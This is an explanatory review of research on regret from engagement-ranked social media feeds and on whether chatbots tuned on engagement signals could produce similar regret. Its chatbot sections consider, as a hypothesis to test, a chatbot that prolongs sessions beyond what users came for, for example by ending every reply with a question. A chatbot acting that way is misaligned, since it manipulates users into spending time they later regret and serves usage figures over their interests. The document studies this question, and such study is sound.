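# User regret from engagement-ranked feeds, and whether it carries over to chatbots tuned on engagement

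## Engagement signals, regret and the question of transfer

Facebook, X, TikTok and similar services show each user a feed, a stream of posts or videos that software orders for that person. In an *engagement-ranked feed*, the software orders items by predicting what the user will do next, such as click, keep watching or reply. It bases these predictions on *engagement signals*, the company's records of what users have done before. Many people who use such feeds say afterwards that they regret the time they spent on them.

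Chatbots now take up some of the same hours as feeds. Some companies train them, or choose which version to release, using similar records, such as whether the user sends another message. This gives reason to expect the same regret, but people may come to a chatbot for quite different reasons than they come to a feed. The expectation therefore needs checking one step at a time, and separately for *companion chatbots*, which companies offer as a character, friend or partner, and general assistants, which are for tasks such as drafting a letter, fixing code or explaining a tax form.

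### Ranking a feed

A platform the size of X holds far more posts than anyone could look at, so the first job is to cut the pile down. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed the code that the company released in 2025 from the finished timeline back to its inputs. When a user opens the For You timeline, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest are *recommended content*, meaning items from sources the user did not choose to follow or search for. (The number varies. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on feeds and authenticity, puts it at about 500, out of a stock of potentially millions.)

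Next, a machine-learning model predicts how the user would react to each candidate. In X's 2025 code, the model outputs 15 probabilities, one for each kind of reaction, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The description published with X's May 2026 code includes the chances that the user will watch the video, linger on the post, or mute or block its author. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the company's public explanation of Facebook's suggested posts, includes predictions of how long the user will look at a post and whether they will take a screenshot of it. These predictions are based on past behaviour, so in effect the model estimates how people like this user have reacted to posts like this one.

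Then the system boils the predictions down to a single number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a like × chance of a like) + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports the weights that X published in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In a made-up example, a user has a 2% chance of replying to post A, a 3% chance of retweeting it and a 20% chance of liking it, so it scores 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.40. Post B is easier to like and gives less to argue with, so its chances are 0.5%, 5% and 40%. It scores about 0.32 and ranks below A. In August 2026 X published new weights, in which a reply counts for only 5.0. If the other two weights had stayed the same, A would score 0.23 and B about 0.28. The order would flip because the company valued replies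 less, even though the user had not changed.

Outsiders cannot always see that judgment. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, with the working values kept elsewhere. Readers of the code could see which reactions the system predicts, but not which ones raise an item's ranking.

Finally, the system sorts the posts by score, marks down repeated posts by the same author, removes anything that breaks the rules, and inserts the advertisements. To decide whether to adopt a new weight or model, a company can run an *A/B test*, in which it gives different versions to random groups of users and compares their behaviour.

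Why rank by engagement at all? An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the commercial answer: companies tune feeds toward session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention that they can sell to advertisers. Meta describes its own aim as putting the posts of most value to the user higher up. The two accounts can overlap, since people do click on things they value, and X's formula gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so posts likely to annoy the user sink. Still, no item on X's list stands for whether the user will be glad of the hour once it is over. (Ranking of this kind is also a choice. As Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains, Facebook users can switch to a view of the accounts they follow, newest first, with no recommended content.)

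### Training a chatbot

A chatbot writes each reply a word or part of a word at a time, rather than picking from existing posts. Its writing habits come mostly from training done before the user arrived.

That training starts with *pretraining*, in which developers repeatedly adjust a language model until it is good at predicting the next piece of each passage in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it might follow a question with five more questions. So developers usually train it further on examples of good conversations.

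Then come human comparisons. A person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices developers build a *reward model*, a second model that gives any reply a score. The usual recipe ties the scores to the choices with a formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people pick A about 73% of the time.

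During *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because without a limit it tends to produce high-scoring replies that are strange and read badly. Developers also replace some human raters with AI raters, and use tasks that a computer can check, such as sums and code.

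Developers can use engagement signals, which Meta has used in training character chatbots, at two points. They can build the reward model from user behavior, so that a reply scores well if it is likely to bring another message. Or, without changing the training, they can A/B test two finished versions and release the one users returned to more often. Either way, the result is an *engagement-tuned chatbot*. A thumbs-up is a borderline case because it is an engagement signal in the broad sense, but it records approval of one reply, not longer use.

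### Regret and its kinds

Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, call regret a "comparison-based emotion of self-blame". People feel it when they were partly responsible for what happened and realise or imagine that they would now be better off had they decided differently. The paper borrows an example from the psychologist Janet Landman, in which the Tooth Fairy forgets a child's third lost tooth and the child feels disappointment while the parents feel regret.

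Economists have defined regret as the best outcome among the options a person rejected minus the outcome of the one they chose. For a feed, that might be the value of forty minutes of sleep minus the value of forty minutes of video, as the person sees it the next morning. The same forty minutes of video could cause a lot of regret the night before an exam and none on a train.

Regret involves self-blame, which complicates measurement. Zeelenberg and Pieters found that among customers whom a service had let down, regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining. A user who thinks an app tricked them may feel more anger at the company than regret about their own choice, and a survey that asks only about regret could miss them.

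People can regret something they did or something they failed to do. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, students read about two investors who each lost $1,200, one by buying a stock and the other by holding on to the same stock. A large majority expected the buyer to feel worse. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in the 1990s that this pattern reverses over time, because recent regrets tend to be about actions, while people looking back over their lives dwell on what they never did. Kahneman disagreed in part, suggesting that the long-run regrets are mostly wistful and not very painful. The three then ran studies together and reported in *Varieties of regret* that regretted actions mainly bring up "hot" emotions such as anger.

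The claim about which regrets people mention looks better supported than the claim about which ones hurt more. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) reproduced the temporal pattern. FORRT's replication database entry, *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, records a 2022 attempt by Yeung and Feldman as mixed, with weaker effects in three studies and no support in another. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (2016) reports that adults listed more inactions than actions among their life regrets, but that the actions hurt slightly more and time did not change the balance.

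People can regret an evening on a feed both as an action, scrolling, and as an inaction, not going to bed. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, treated it as an action, and because regret over actions tends to come quickly, they asked people about their regret at the end of each day. This method suits single sessions, but it cannot capture what someone might think at sixty about several thousand such evenings. Nobody has used today's chatbots for long enough to have that kind of regret about them.

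Zeelenberg and Pieters also distinguish regret over an outcome from regret over the process that led to it. Someone who drives home slightly drunk and arrives safely may still regret it the next morning. Acting against one's own plans seems to cause process regret too. In earlier studies using invented scenarios, people's own memories and a national election, the pair found that people felt more regret when they had not acted as they intended, regardless of the outcome.

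A person's *stated intention* is what they say they opened the app to do, when asked beforehand or at the start. The *intention gap* is the difference between their intended and actual use. Someone who opens an app to answer one message and looks up forty minutes later may regret how it happened even if the videos were good. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) found that the intention gap predicted regret better than session length did.

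Regret in this sense involves comparing a choice with an alternative, which low mood does not require, though the two are easy to confuse. A woman who learns from her feed that an old teacher has died may be sad all evening without wishing she had not looked. Zeelenberg and Pieters tested 252 first-year students and found a correlation of 0.43 between a tendency to feel regret and a general tendency toward negative feeling, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in one unexplained by the other.

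Regret, addiction and heavy use are different things. In the research that Ahmed and colleagues review, problematic use means "compulsive and addictive patterns of use that lead to distress or impairment". A student who spends one Sunday afternoon watching videos and wishes she had gone swimming feels regret, but she is not addicted. Addiction would be more like repeatedly trying and failing to stop while falling badly behind on her coursework. Heavy use need not involve either. A grandfather who spends two hours every evening in a group chat with relatives abroad is a heavy user by screen time, but he would gladly do it again.

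For chatbots, it also helps to distinguish two kinds of regret. *Time regret* is the judgment, after a session, that the time would have been better spent otherwise, such as an hour spent planning a holiday the person was never going to take. *Consequence regret* is regret over something a person believed, said or did because of a system's output, such as sending a furious message to a sister after a chatbot interpreted her texts. Feeds can also lead to consequence regret, for example when someone buys a useless supplement they saw in one. But consequence regret can follow a two-minute exchange in which the chatbot did exactly what the user asked and no time was lost, so evidence of one kind of regret is not evidence of the other.

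### Five conditions for feed-like time regret

For time regret to arise with chatbots in the way it is supposed to arise with feeds, five things would have to be true:

1. The company tunes the chatbot on continued use.
2. The chatbot has means of prolonging a session whatever the user came for.
3. Users arrive without a firm aim, or drift from the one they had.
4. The time displaces something they value more.
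5. They recognise the loss afterwards.

People can regret an afternoon of solitaire, a game that isn't tuned on engagement. So conditions 3 to 5 could produce some regret by themselves, but the regret would be *feed-like*, meaning a product of the tuning, only if conditions 1 and 2 also held.

The best evidence on whether a chatbot is tuned on engagement would be the company's own account of what its reward model predicts or which measures decide a release. A target such as "the user sends another message" or "the user returns tomorrow" would count as evidence that it is. Training on raters' judgments and checkable tasks, with release decisions that ignore or even penalise usage, would count as evidence against. Advertising income gives a company a motive to tune on engagement but is little evidence that it does so. A company's silence is weak evidence either way, given how little X's 2025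 release revealed about its weights.

Long conversations are weak evidence that a chatbot is prolonging use, since a user may need ten messages to get one decent answer. It would help to run an experiment that adds or removes a particular habit, such as ending every reply with a question, for random groups of users and compares how long they stay. The prolonging condition would not be met if sessions mostly ended once the job was done, or if users needed the extra messages for the job.

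Researchers need to record users' aims at the time of use. They can do this with *experience sampling*, which means asking people short questions during use instead of in one later survey, and then compare what users said they intended with what they did. Frequent answers like "just passing the time" would support the condition. So would conversations that wander from their starting point and leave users saying they had not meant to go there. Specific requests and prompt exits would be evidence against it. Some drift is welcome, though: a person who asks about a rash and ends up reading about the immune system may be delighted. With a companion chatbot, the conversation may itself be the aim, so a long one would not be a departure from it.

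Displacement depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. Researchers could study this with time diaries, or with an experiment in which some users stop using the chatbot for a few weeks and researchers record what they do instead. If they sleep, see friends or catch up on overdue work, the condition holds. If the chatbot mostly replaces a slower way of doing the same task, or an hour of scrolling, the user loses little and may even save time.

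Recognition is the only one of the five that researchers can test just by asking people, preferably soon after a session and in the same words that feed studies use. If a substantial share said they would rather have spent the time otherwise, that would be evidence of recognition, especially if the share rose with the intention gap. A low share would be harder to interpret. It could mean that users lost nothing of value, or that they lost something without noticing, perhaps because a long exchange leaves behind a plan or a draft that looks like work. The most direct test of the whole chain would randomly assign people to an engagement-tuned chatbot or an otherwise identical one without the tuning, then ask both groups whether they regret the time.

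## How much regret and lost time feed users report

### Wishing a platform away

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 online survey of 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 by the Harris Poll, a polling firm. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the firm's chief executive, Will Johnson, presented the results in a New York Times article, which The Salt Lake Tribune also ran as *What does Gen Z really think about social media?* (2024). Respondents said whether they wished each of several platforms and products "was never invented". Half said yes for X, 47% for TikTok, 43% for Snapchat, 37% for Facebook and 34% for Instagram. The shares were much lower for the smartphone (21%), messaging apps (19%), Netflix (17%), the internet itself (17%) and YouTube (15%).

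Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch later called these answers "regret", in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes. But regret involves self-blame, and the respondents weren't responsible for the platforms' invention. Someone who has never had an account on X might wish it didn't exist because of its effect on elections. In the same survey, 60% thought social media had a negative impact on society, while 29% said it had hurt them personally and 52% said it had benefited them. Conversely, someone may regret spending every Sunday on YouTube and still be glad it exists, because it taught him to fix his boiler.

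Haidt and Johnson compare their results with a 2014 survey in which more than 71% of smokers regretted ever starting. That question was about the smokers' own decision, so the equivalent for social media would be whether people regret opening an account, or regret the hours they have spent there since.

The share of people who wish TikTok had never existed also depends on whom pollsters ask. In March 2026 the Harris Poll found that 25% of Gen Z respondents wished this, according to MediaPost's *Gen Z Is Always On TikTok, But They Don't Like It Anymore*. The drop from 47% may not reflect a change in opinion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is already nostalgic for TikTok*, attributes several of the poll's results to Gen Z TikTok users in particular, and people who use an app are probably less likely to wish it had never existed than people who don't. Even so, 43% in the 2026 poll said TikTok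 felt more mentally draining than before.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) offer an economic explanation for why people would use an app every day and want it gone, which they call a product market trap. Each new user makes it a little harder for everyone else to stay away, because news and gossip move to the app. Eventually a student joins to avoid being left out, and ends up worse off than if the app had never existed.

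They tested the idea on more than 1,000 US college students. Students first said how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they said how much they would want if the researchers were also asking all other participants at their university to deactivate. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to have all participants at their university deactivate, including themselves. The researchers told students that their answers could lead to real offers at randomly drawn prices, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly. The averages for current users were as follows.

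| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The researchers ask the others to leave too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants on campus leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. When the researchers asked users whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The first measure concerned a month off with one's friends and the second concerned permanent abolition, so the two need not match, but it isn't obvious why the share should be lower on the second measure for TikTok and higher for Instagram. When non-users are included, 57% of respondents preferred a world without TikTok and 58% preferred one without Instagram.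 For map apps, which the researchers included as a comparison, the share was 5%.

The campus-wide question was also less concrete than the first one. The joint deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, according to *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an early draft of the study. In the Instagram survey, participants put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even more negatively, which suggests that doubt about the plan did not produce the result.

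This kind of trap doesn't require anyone to waste time, and according to the draft, it can catch people with perfect self-control. A student who checks Instagram for ten minutes a day, exactly as she planned, might still pay to be rid of it. Luxury goods take up little of their owners' time, but when the researchers surveyed people who had bought brands such as Gucci and Rolex, 44% would have preferred a world without any such brands.

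### Regretting the time

In a Pew study of American teenagers, 28% of TikTok users said they spent too much time there, and 44% of parents said the same about their teens, according to Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026). In a Harris Poll of Gen Z, 24% said they felt guilty about the time they spent scrolling, and 31% said they scrolled out of habit. The Harris figures come second-hand from a short summary, Briefly's *Gen Z pulling back from social media, except TikTok, survey finds*.

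Interviews help explain such answers. Young adults told Coventry University researchers that their social media use was "wasted time" that crowded out things they valued more, and many felt ashamed of it. A 23-year-old student in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* said of long spells on her phone, "I feel guilty because I know I'm wasting my time." A few interviews cannot establish how common such regret is. Frankow, Bayor and colleagues (2025), in *Regret on Social Network Sites*, also found regret over oversharing, hostile exchanges, comparing oneself with others and seeing distressing content. A survey that asked only "do you regret using social media?" would not separate these from regret over lost time.

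Eoin Whelan of the University of Galway asked 389 people aged 20 to 24, all of whom had used social media as teenagers, to rate 20 possible regrets about their teenage years on a seven-point scale. The psychologist Chris Ferguson describes the study in a post that the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpts as *Do teens regret their social media use?*. Too much time on social media ranked 13th. The top five regrets were not sticking up for oneself, being too self-conscious, not documenting memories, not learning practical life skills and not getting help with mental health. The social media item ranked 11th among women and 13th among men, and Ferguson calculates that the difference was very small.

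Whelan concludes that time on social media is not among young adults' most potent regrets. That seems right, but they could regret it quite strongly and still regret twelve other things more. Four of the top five regrets on the list are also things people failed to do, as one would expect of regrets from years ago, whereas the social media item is something they did. The list may also split a single loss across several items, since a man who spent his evenings on Instagram at fifteen might now say he regrets never learning to cook.

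Regret over time on social media also didn't predict how satisfied Whelan's participants were with their lives. Ferguson takes this as a sign that the regret may come more from the current panic about social media than from anything important. That may be right, but most other regrets on the list didn't predict satisfaction either, and only those about not working harder at school and not exercising were associated with lower satisfaction.

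These studies all rely on what people say, whereas Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure overuse from behaviour in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use, and had them install an Android app that logged their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

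In the opening survey, participants read that some people feel they use their smartphones too much, while others are happy with their use or would like to use them more. They then chose between "I use my smartphone too much", "the right amount" and "too little". More than half chose "too much", and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Most still thought their phone made their life better, while 19% thought it made their life worse.

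In one of two treatments, the economists offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments stopped. The lasting reduction suggests that the apps are habit-forming, meaning that using them today increases the desire to use them tomorrow.

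Another group got a tool for setting daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override them. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were already spending as much time on apps like Instagram as they wanted.

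To turn these results into a share of use, the economists modelled the difference between what people want in advance and what they do when the time comes:

value of use, judged in advance = u(x)

value of use, judged in the moment = u(x) + γx

Here x is the amount of use, u(x) is what that use is worth to the person, and γ is the strength of temptation. People use as much as they would have chosen beforehand if γ is zero, and more if it is positive. The economists assumed that the limits removed temptation completely, which is cautious because limits probably leave some of it in place. That gives a direct effect of 22 minutes a day. But use is also habit-forming, so in the model, removing temptation permanently would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

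This figure is a share of time on six kinds of app, including the web browser, so it does not cover all phone use and is not limited to feeds. TikTok was not among the six. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the economists add that short video has grown dramatically since the experiment, which could have changed the figure. They also report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

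Participants expected most of the 48 minutes of overuse, much as a smoker who would like to quit may fully expect to be smoking next month. The comparison group's predictions of their use over the next three weeks were too low by only six minutes a day, about 4%.

Allcott and colleagues also estimate that the excess use cost about $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 minutes a day, the excess comes to nearly 17 hours, so the loss is less than 30 cents an hour. This is surprisingly little, perhaps because the unwanted hours were worth only slightly less to users than whatever they gave up. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions, and the loss could be much larger for the heaviest users.

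### Regretting particular videos

In 2019 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published 28 stories of bad experiences on YouTube. For its later study, *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that counted the videos they watched and let them report any they regretted. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them sent in 3,362 reports.

Recommended videos accounted for 71% of the reports, a figure that became the headline but means little by itself. The journalist Casey Newton pointed out that recommendations also account for most of the time people spend watching YouTube (Tubefilter, 2021), and Mozilla itself cites a YouTube executive's figure of at least 70%. One would expect a share of about that size even if viewers regretted recommended videos no more often than others.

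The rate of regret is more informative. Volunteers reported regretting 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, against 9.6 of every 10,000 they had searched for. By those figures, the rate was about 45% higher for recommended videos, though Mozilla gives 40%. This is some evidence that people are less happy with videos a system picks for them than with videos they search for. Fortune (2021) reasonably found the difference unsurprising, since someone who searches for "how to bleed a radiator" has a good idea of what will come up. The comparison does not show how often the same people would have regretted videos from another kind of recommendation system.

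Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Among the reported videos that its reviewers thought YouTube should not host or recommend, the most common problems were misinformation and violent or graphic content, with hate speech and spam also frequent. So the reports are largely about bad content, not lost time. Regret of this sort was also rare, at about one recommended video in 720. Someone who watched twenty a day would file a report roughly every five weeks, and could waste every evening in between on perfectly pleasant videos without ever touching the button. (The true rate of regret is probably higher, since many people would not bother to report.)

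### Where the measures agree and disagree

The best-supported finding is that many people spend more time on these apps than they would choose in advance. The main evidence is the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, because phones recorded the time and participants restricted their own future use. The surveys also support this finding, but their percentages depend heavily on the question. A teenager can report spending "too much time" on an app without feeling much regret. Fewer people report guilt, which is closer to regret.

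Memory affects some of these results more than others. Mozilla's volunteers could report a video while it was still on the screen, whereas Whelan's participants looked back several years, after a long public argument about what social media does to teenagers. Some of them may have come to regret their use because of that argument, yet the item still ranked only 13th. Wording also matters. The Harris Poll raised the idea of abolishing a platform with respondents, and Mozilla named its extension RegretsReporter. Allcott and colleagues at least told people that others were content with their phones.

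None of the three large projects that measured behaviour or used real stakes had a representative sample of users. Mozilla's volunteers had joined a campaign about YouTube's recommendations, and may have been quicker than most to find fault with them. Bursztyn and colleagues studied students, who probably lose more than most people by missing what their friends are talking about. Allcott and colleagues recruited their participants on Facebook and Instagram, but the estimated effect of self-control problems rose when they reweighted the sample to resemble American adults.

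The findings differ most for YouTube. Only 15% of the young adults in the 2024 Harris Poll wished it had never been invented, the lowest figure for anything they were asked about. Haidt and Johnson suggest that people have little regret about technology that lets them find videos and information without algorithms meant to hook them. But YouTube runs largely on recommendations, and participants in the phone experiment named it among the apps they found especially tempting. People can evidently value a product, struggle to limit their time on it and dislike some of what it recommends, so a low score on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others.

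None of these studies changed how a feed was ranked and then measured regret. The limits and payments changed how long people spent on the apps, and the students were putting a price on a platform's existence, including their friends' presence on it. The 48 minutes a day is an average over weeks, so it doesn't show which evenings people wished they had spent differently. To learn that, researchers have to ask about single sessions, as Guo and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues did.

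## Which feed sessions people regret

People regret some feed sessions much more than others. When Ahmed and colleagues had 21 people rate their social media sessions for a week, stable differences between participants accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in regret. The rest came from differences between sessions by the same person. To learn what distinguishes the sessions people regret, researchers have to log what people do on their phones and ask about particular sessions. Four small studies of Android users have done this.

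### Recording a session

Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, logged 86,402 app uses by 45 American adults over two weeks. The later studies borrow from their design. In about one use in nine, the participant answered a short prompt when opening the app, partway through, or just after closing it. The prompt asked whether they were using the app "to achieve a specific goal" or "to browse, explore, or pass the time". The researchers call the first instrumental use and the second habitual use. Participants who had just closed an app also rated how meaningfully they had spent their time.

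Someone can look at kittens for ten minutes, find it meaningless and still be glad she did it, so a lack of meaning isn't the same as regret. The two are probably related, though, because earlier research on Facebook found that people answered the question about meaning much as they answered one about wasting their time.

In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) followed 29 people for a week on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk, and asked them directly about regret. They treated each app as a set of features, such as direct messages, stories and suggested posts. The distinction matters because an hour on Instagram could be spent chatting to a cousin or watching strangers' videos.

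In the summer of 2024, Guo and colleagues had 17 adults in the United States install software that sampled their phone use for a week. Whenever a participant opened an app during a sampled period, the software displayed the question "why are you here" with seven possible answers, including "communicate or interact with others", "browse social media" and "no specific goal". It then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants looked back through the screenshots and rated each session from 1 to 7 on the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". They rated 3,946 sessions, covering about 183 hours of phone use.

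The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images, to classify 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit. The model first described each screenshot in words and then assigned it to a category, such as messaging, searching, viewing recommended content or reading comments.

To check the model, two researchers labelled 500 screenshots and settled their disagreements. The model's category matched theirs about 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.74 between the model and the agreed labels, and 0.84 between the two researchers' original labels. These figures leave out X, which the team dropped because its recommended and followed feeds often look identical in a screenshot. The model was poor at recognising posts that friends had shared, but these were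 rare.

Ahmed and colleagues surveyed people sooner, right after they left a social media app. The participants were mostly undergraduates, with an average age of 21.8, and they completed the short survey for 1,445 sessions. Half the sessions were on Instagram. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes, and the longest lasted almost two and a half hours.

The average regret rating in that study was 3.46 out of 7, a little below the middle of the scale. The researchers classed a session as regretful if its rating was above that participant's own median, and 34% of sessions met this definition. Someone who never gave a rating above 3 could still have many regretful sessions, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often people regret using social media.

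### Opening an app for no reason

Participants in Guo and colleagues' study were most likely to regret sessions they began with no specific goal. Sessions begun to browse social media came next, followed by those begun for entertainment or information, which did not differ reliably from each other. Participants regretted sessions less when they had wanted to communicate, and least when they had wanted to get something done.

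Having an aim helps, but regret also depends on what the aim is. When people opened a social media app intending to browse, their median regret was 5, meaning they somewhat agreed with the statement of regret. When they came to communicate, it was 3, or mild disagreement. The averages were closer, at 3.95 for browsing and about 3 for communicating, so many people browsed without regret.

One participant explained that going on Facebook as a deliberate break felt fine, but going there to avoid another task did not. The two kinds of session might look identical in a log of screen time and might even involve the same posts.

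Lukoff and colleagues had found something similar with their measure of meaning. On a seven-point scale, habitual use scored 0.68 points lower than instrumental use, after they allowed for the type of activity and the time of day. Browsing social media scored 0.67 points lower than using the phone to get things done, and entertainment scored 0.56 points lower. Communicating and looking for information scored about as well as getting things done. Browsing social media out of habit would therefore score about 1.35 points lower than instrumental use to get things done, on a measure that averaged only 3.0.

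At the end of that study, participants also said how often they would like to use their phones for each purpose, and browsing social media came last. This makes it less likely that they were happy to spend time on things they found meaningless, although two weeks of questions about meaning may have influenced their answers.

In interviews, several participants described picking up the phone without noticing. One woman had told her fiancé she wouldn't look at Facebook while they watched television, and about ten minutes later he had to point out that she was. Lukoff and colleagues call this a loss of autonomy rather than a loss of self-control, because people rarely described a temptation they had tried and failed to resist.

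### What people were looking at

Guo and colleagues classified each social media session by the activity that took up most of it. People regretted viewing recommended content and reading comments about equally. They regretted viewing posts from accounts they followed less, and searching or messaging less still. Participants described recommended posts as "random", and one said he felt less regret about an article he had gone looking for. Similarly, Mozilla's volunteers reported regretting recommended YouTube videos more often than videos they had searched for.

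To test whether people simply look at recommended content when they have nothing better to do and regret the idleness, the researchers fitted a statistical model that included the person's stated intention, the length of the session, the app, and the share of the session spent on each activity. The share spent on recommended content still predicted regret, as did the shares spent on comments and on posts from followed accounts.

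The result for comments may reflect regret about what people read rather than the time they spent. One participant regretted reading comments on political news because so many were obnoxious, and the question did not distinguish between the two kinds of regret.

Which app people used made less difference to regret once the model included what they did there, though the remaining difference between apps only narrowly missed statistical significance. The apps did lead people to spend their time differently. Instagram sessions tended to start with messages and posts from followed accounts, and recommended content took up more of the screen after about a minute. On TikTok, recommended content dominated from the start. On Reddit, people began in the feed and then went into discussion threads.

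Cho and colleagues suggest that different features lead to regret in different ways. Features that show posts from followed accounts encourage people to keep checking, but the new posts soon run out, so many of the checks bring little reward. Recommended posts placed beside a feature people came to use, such as the suggested posts beside Instagram's search box, distract them from what they meant to do. Short recommended videos make it easy to watch just one more. Participants decided whether they regretted a session by weighing what they had got from a feature against what they could have done without the phone.

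Ranking apps by session regret gives a very different order from ranking them by how many people wish they didn't exist. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, YouTube had the highest average regret (3.80), followed by TikTok (3.61), while X (2.53) and LinkedIn (1.70) had much lower averages. The figures for X and LinkedIn are rough because those apps accounted for only a small share of the sessions. In the 2024 Harris Poll, however, young adults were least likely to wish that YouTube didn't exist and most likely to wish that X didn't exist.

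### Starting with a message and ending in the feed

People often switch activities in the middle of a session. When participants in Guo and colleagues' study opened social media to communicate, only 37.3% of the screenshots showed private messaging, while 20.5% showed recommended content, 13.3% posts from followed accounts, and 7.4% comments. People rarely switched the other way, with messaging in only 2.2% of the screenshots from sessions they began in order to browse.

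According to the paper, people who intended to communicate deviated from that intention over 60% of the time. That figure is a share of screenshots, so it describes time on screen. Counting by session gives a similar result, with 90 of 136 sessions including something other than messaging. But the test was so strict that a single screenshot of an advertisement or a notification could count as a deviation. So could watching a video that a friend had just sent, which most people would consider part of the conversation.

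Drift of this kind made surprisingly little difference to regret. Sessions that consisted only of messaging had an average rating of 2.87, and those that included something else had 3.02. Both were far below the 3.95 for sessions that people began in order to browse. (In reviewing this work, Ahmed and colleagues write that regret was highest when behaviour departed from the original goal, but the ratings don't show that.)

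One reason, Guo and colleagues suggest, could be that people who have answered their friend feel the session was worthwhile, whatever came after. Another is that their test treated large and small departures alike. A participant said that starting with a message was usually a good sign, but that she was much more likely to regret the session if she messaged for 30 seconds and then spent half an hour on the app. Averaging sessions like hers with ten-second glances at the feed would hide the difference.

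Lukoff and colleagues' study also suggests that people drift, but it doesn't show how much. The share of instrumental use was 65.6% among people who answered on opening an app, 51.4% among those who answered partway through and 55.7% among those who answered after closing it. The researchers never asked about the same use twice, so these figures come from different sessions. They also prompted people partway through or at the end only after at least 15 seconds of use. An eight-second check of the weather forecast could therefore count in the first group but not in the others, which would make use seem to become less purposeful even if nobody drifted.

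The loss of short, purposeful visits is unlikely to be the whole explanation. From opening to closing, the instrumental share fell by 9.8 percentage points for social media browsing and 7.9 for entertainment, but it did not fall for getting things done, where one would expect the same loss to lower it too.

### Staying longer than intended

Ahmed and colleagues studied drift from intended session length rather than drift between activities. They measured this intention gap by asking participants after each session to compare the time they had spent with the time they had intended to spend, on a scale from 1 ("much less") to 7 ("much more"). The phone recorded the actual duration.

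The researchers then estimated how regret changed with each measure, using models of this form:

regret = the person's usual level + a × intention gap + b × duration

They fitted one model with only the gap, one with only duration and one with both.

| What the model includes | Coefficient for the gap (a) | Coefficient for duration (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration only | | 0.36 |
| Intention gap only | 0.76 | |
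| Both | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The coefficients appear to be points of regret per standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, so minutes can be compared with answers on a seven-point scale. The gap's standard deviation was 1.37 points, so if a person rated one session 1.37 points further towards "much more" than another, their regret would be about three-quarters of a point higher. The model with only the gap predicted regret almost as well as the model with both measures, while the model with only duration did clearly worse.

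The drop in the duration coefficient from 0.36 to 0.18 suggests that time people meant to spend brings relatively little regret. It doesn't show that long sessions are harmless, because unplanned time also makes sessions longer. If a man opens Instagram for five minutes and stays for forty, the extra thirty-five minutes both lengthen the session and create the gap. In the model with both measures, most of the regret over those minutes counts towards the gap, and the duration coefficient reflects whatever is left.

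This may also be why Guo and colleagues found that people regretted longer sessions more, even after controlling for intention and activity. Their prompt recorded why people had come, but not how long they planned to stay. Among people who said they wanted to be entertained, longer sessions were probably more likely to have overrun, so duration could partly reflect the gap between planned and actual use.

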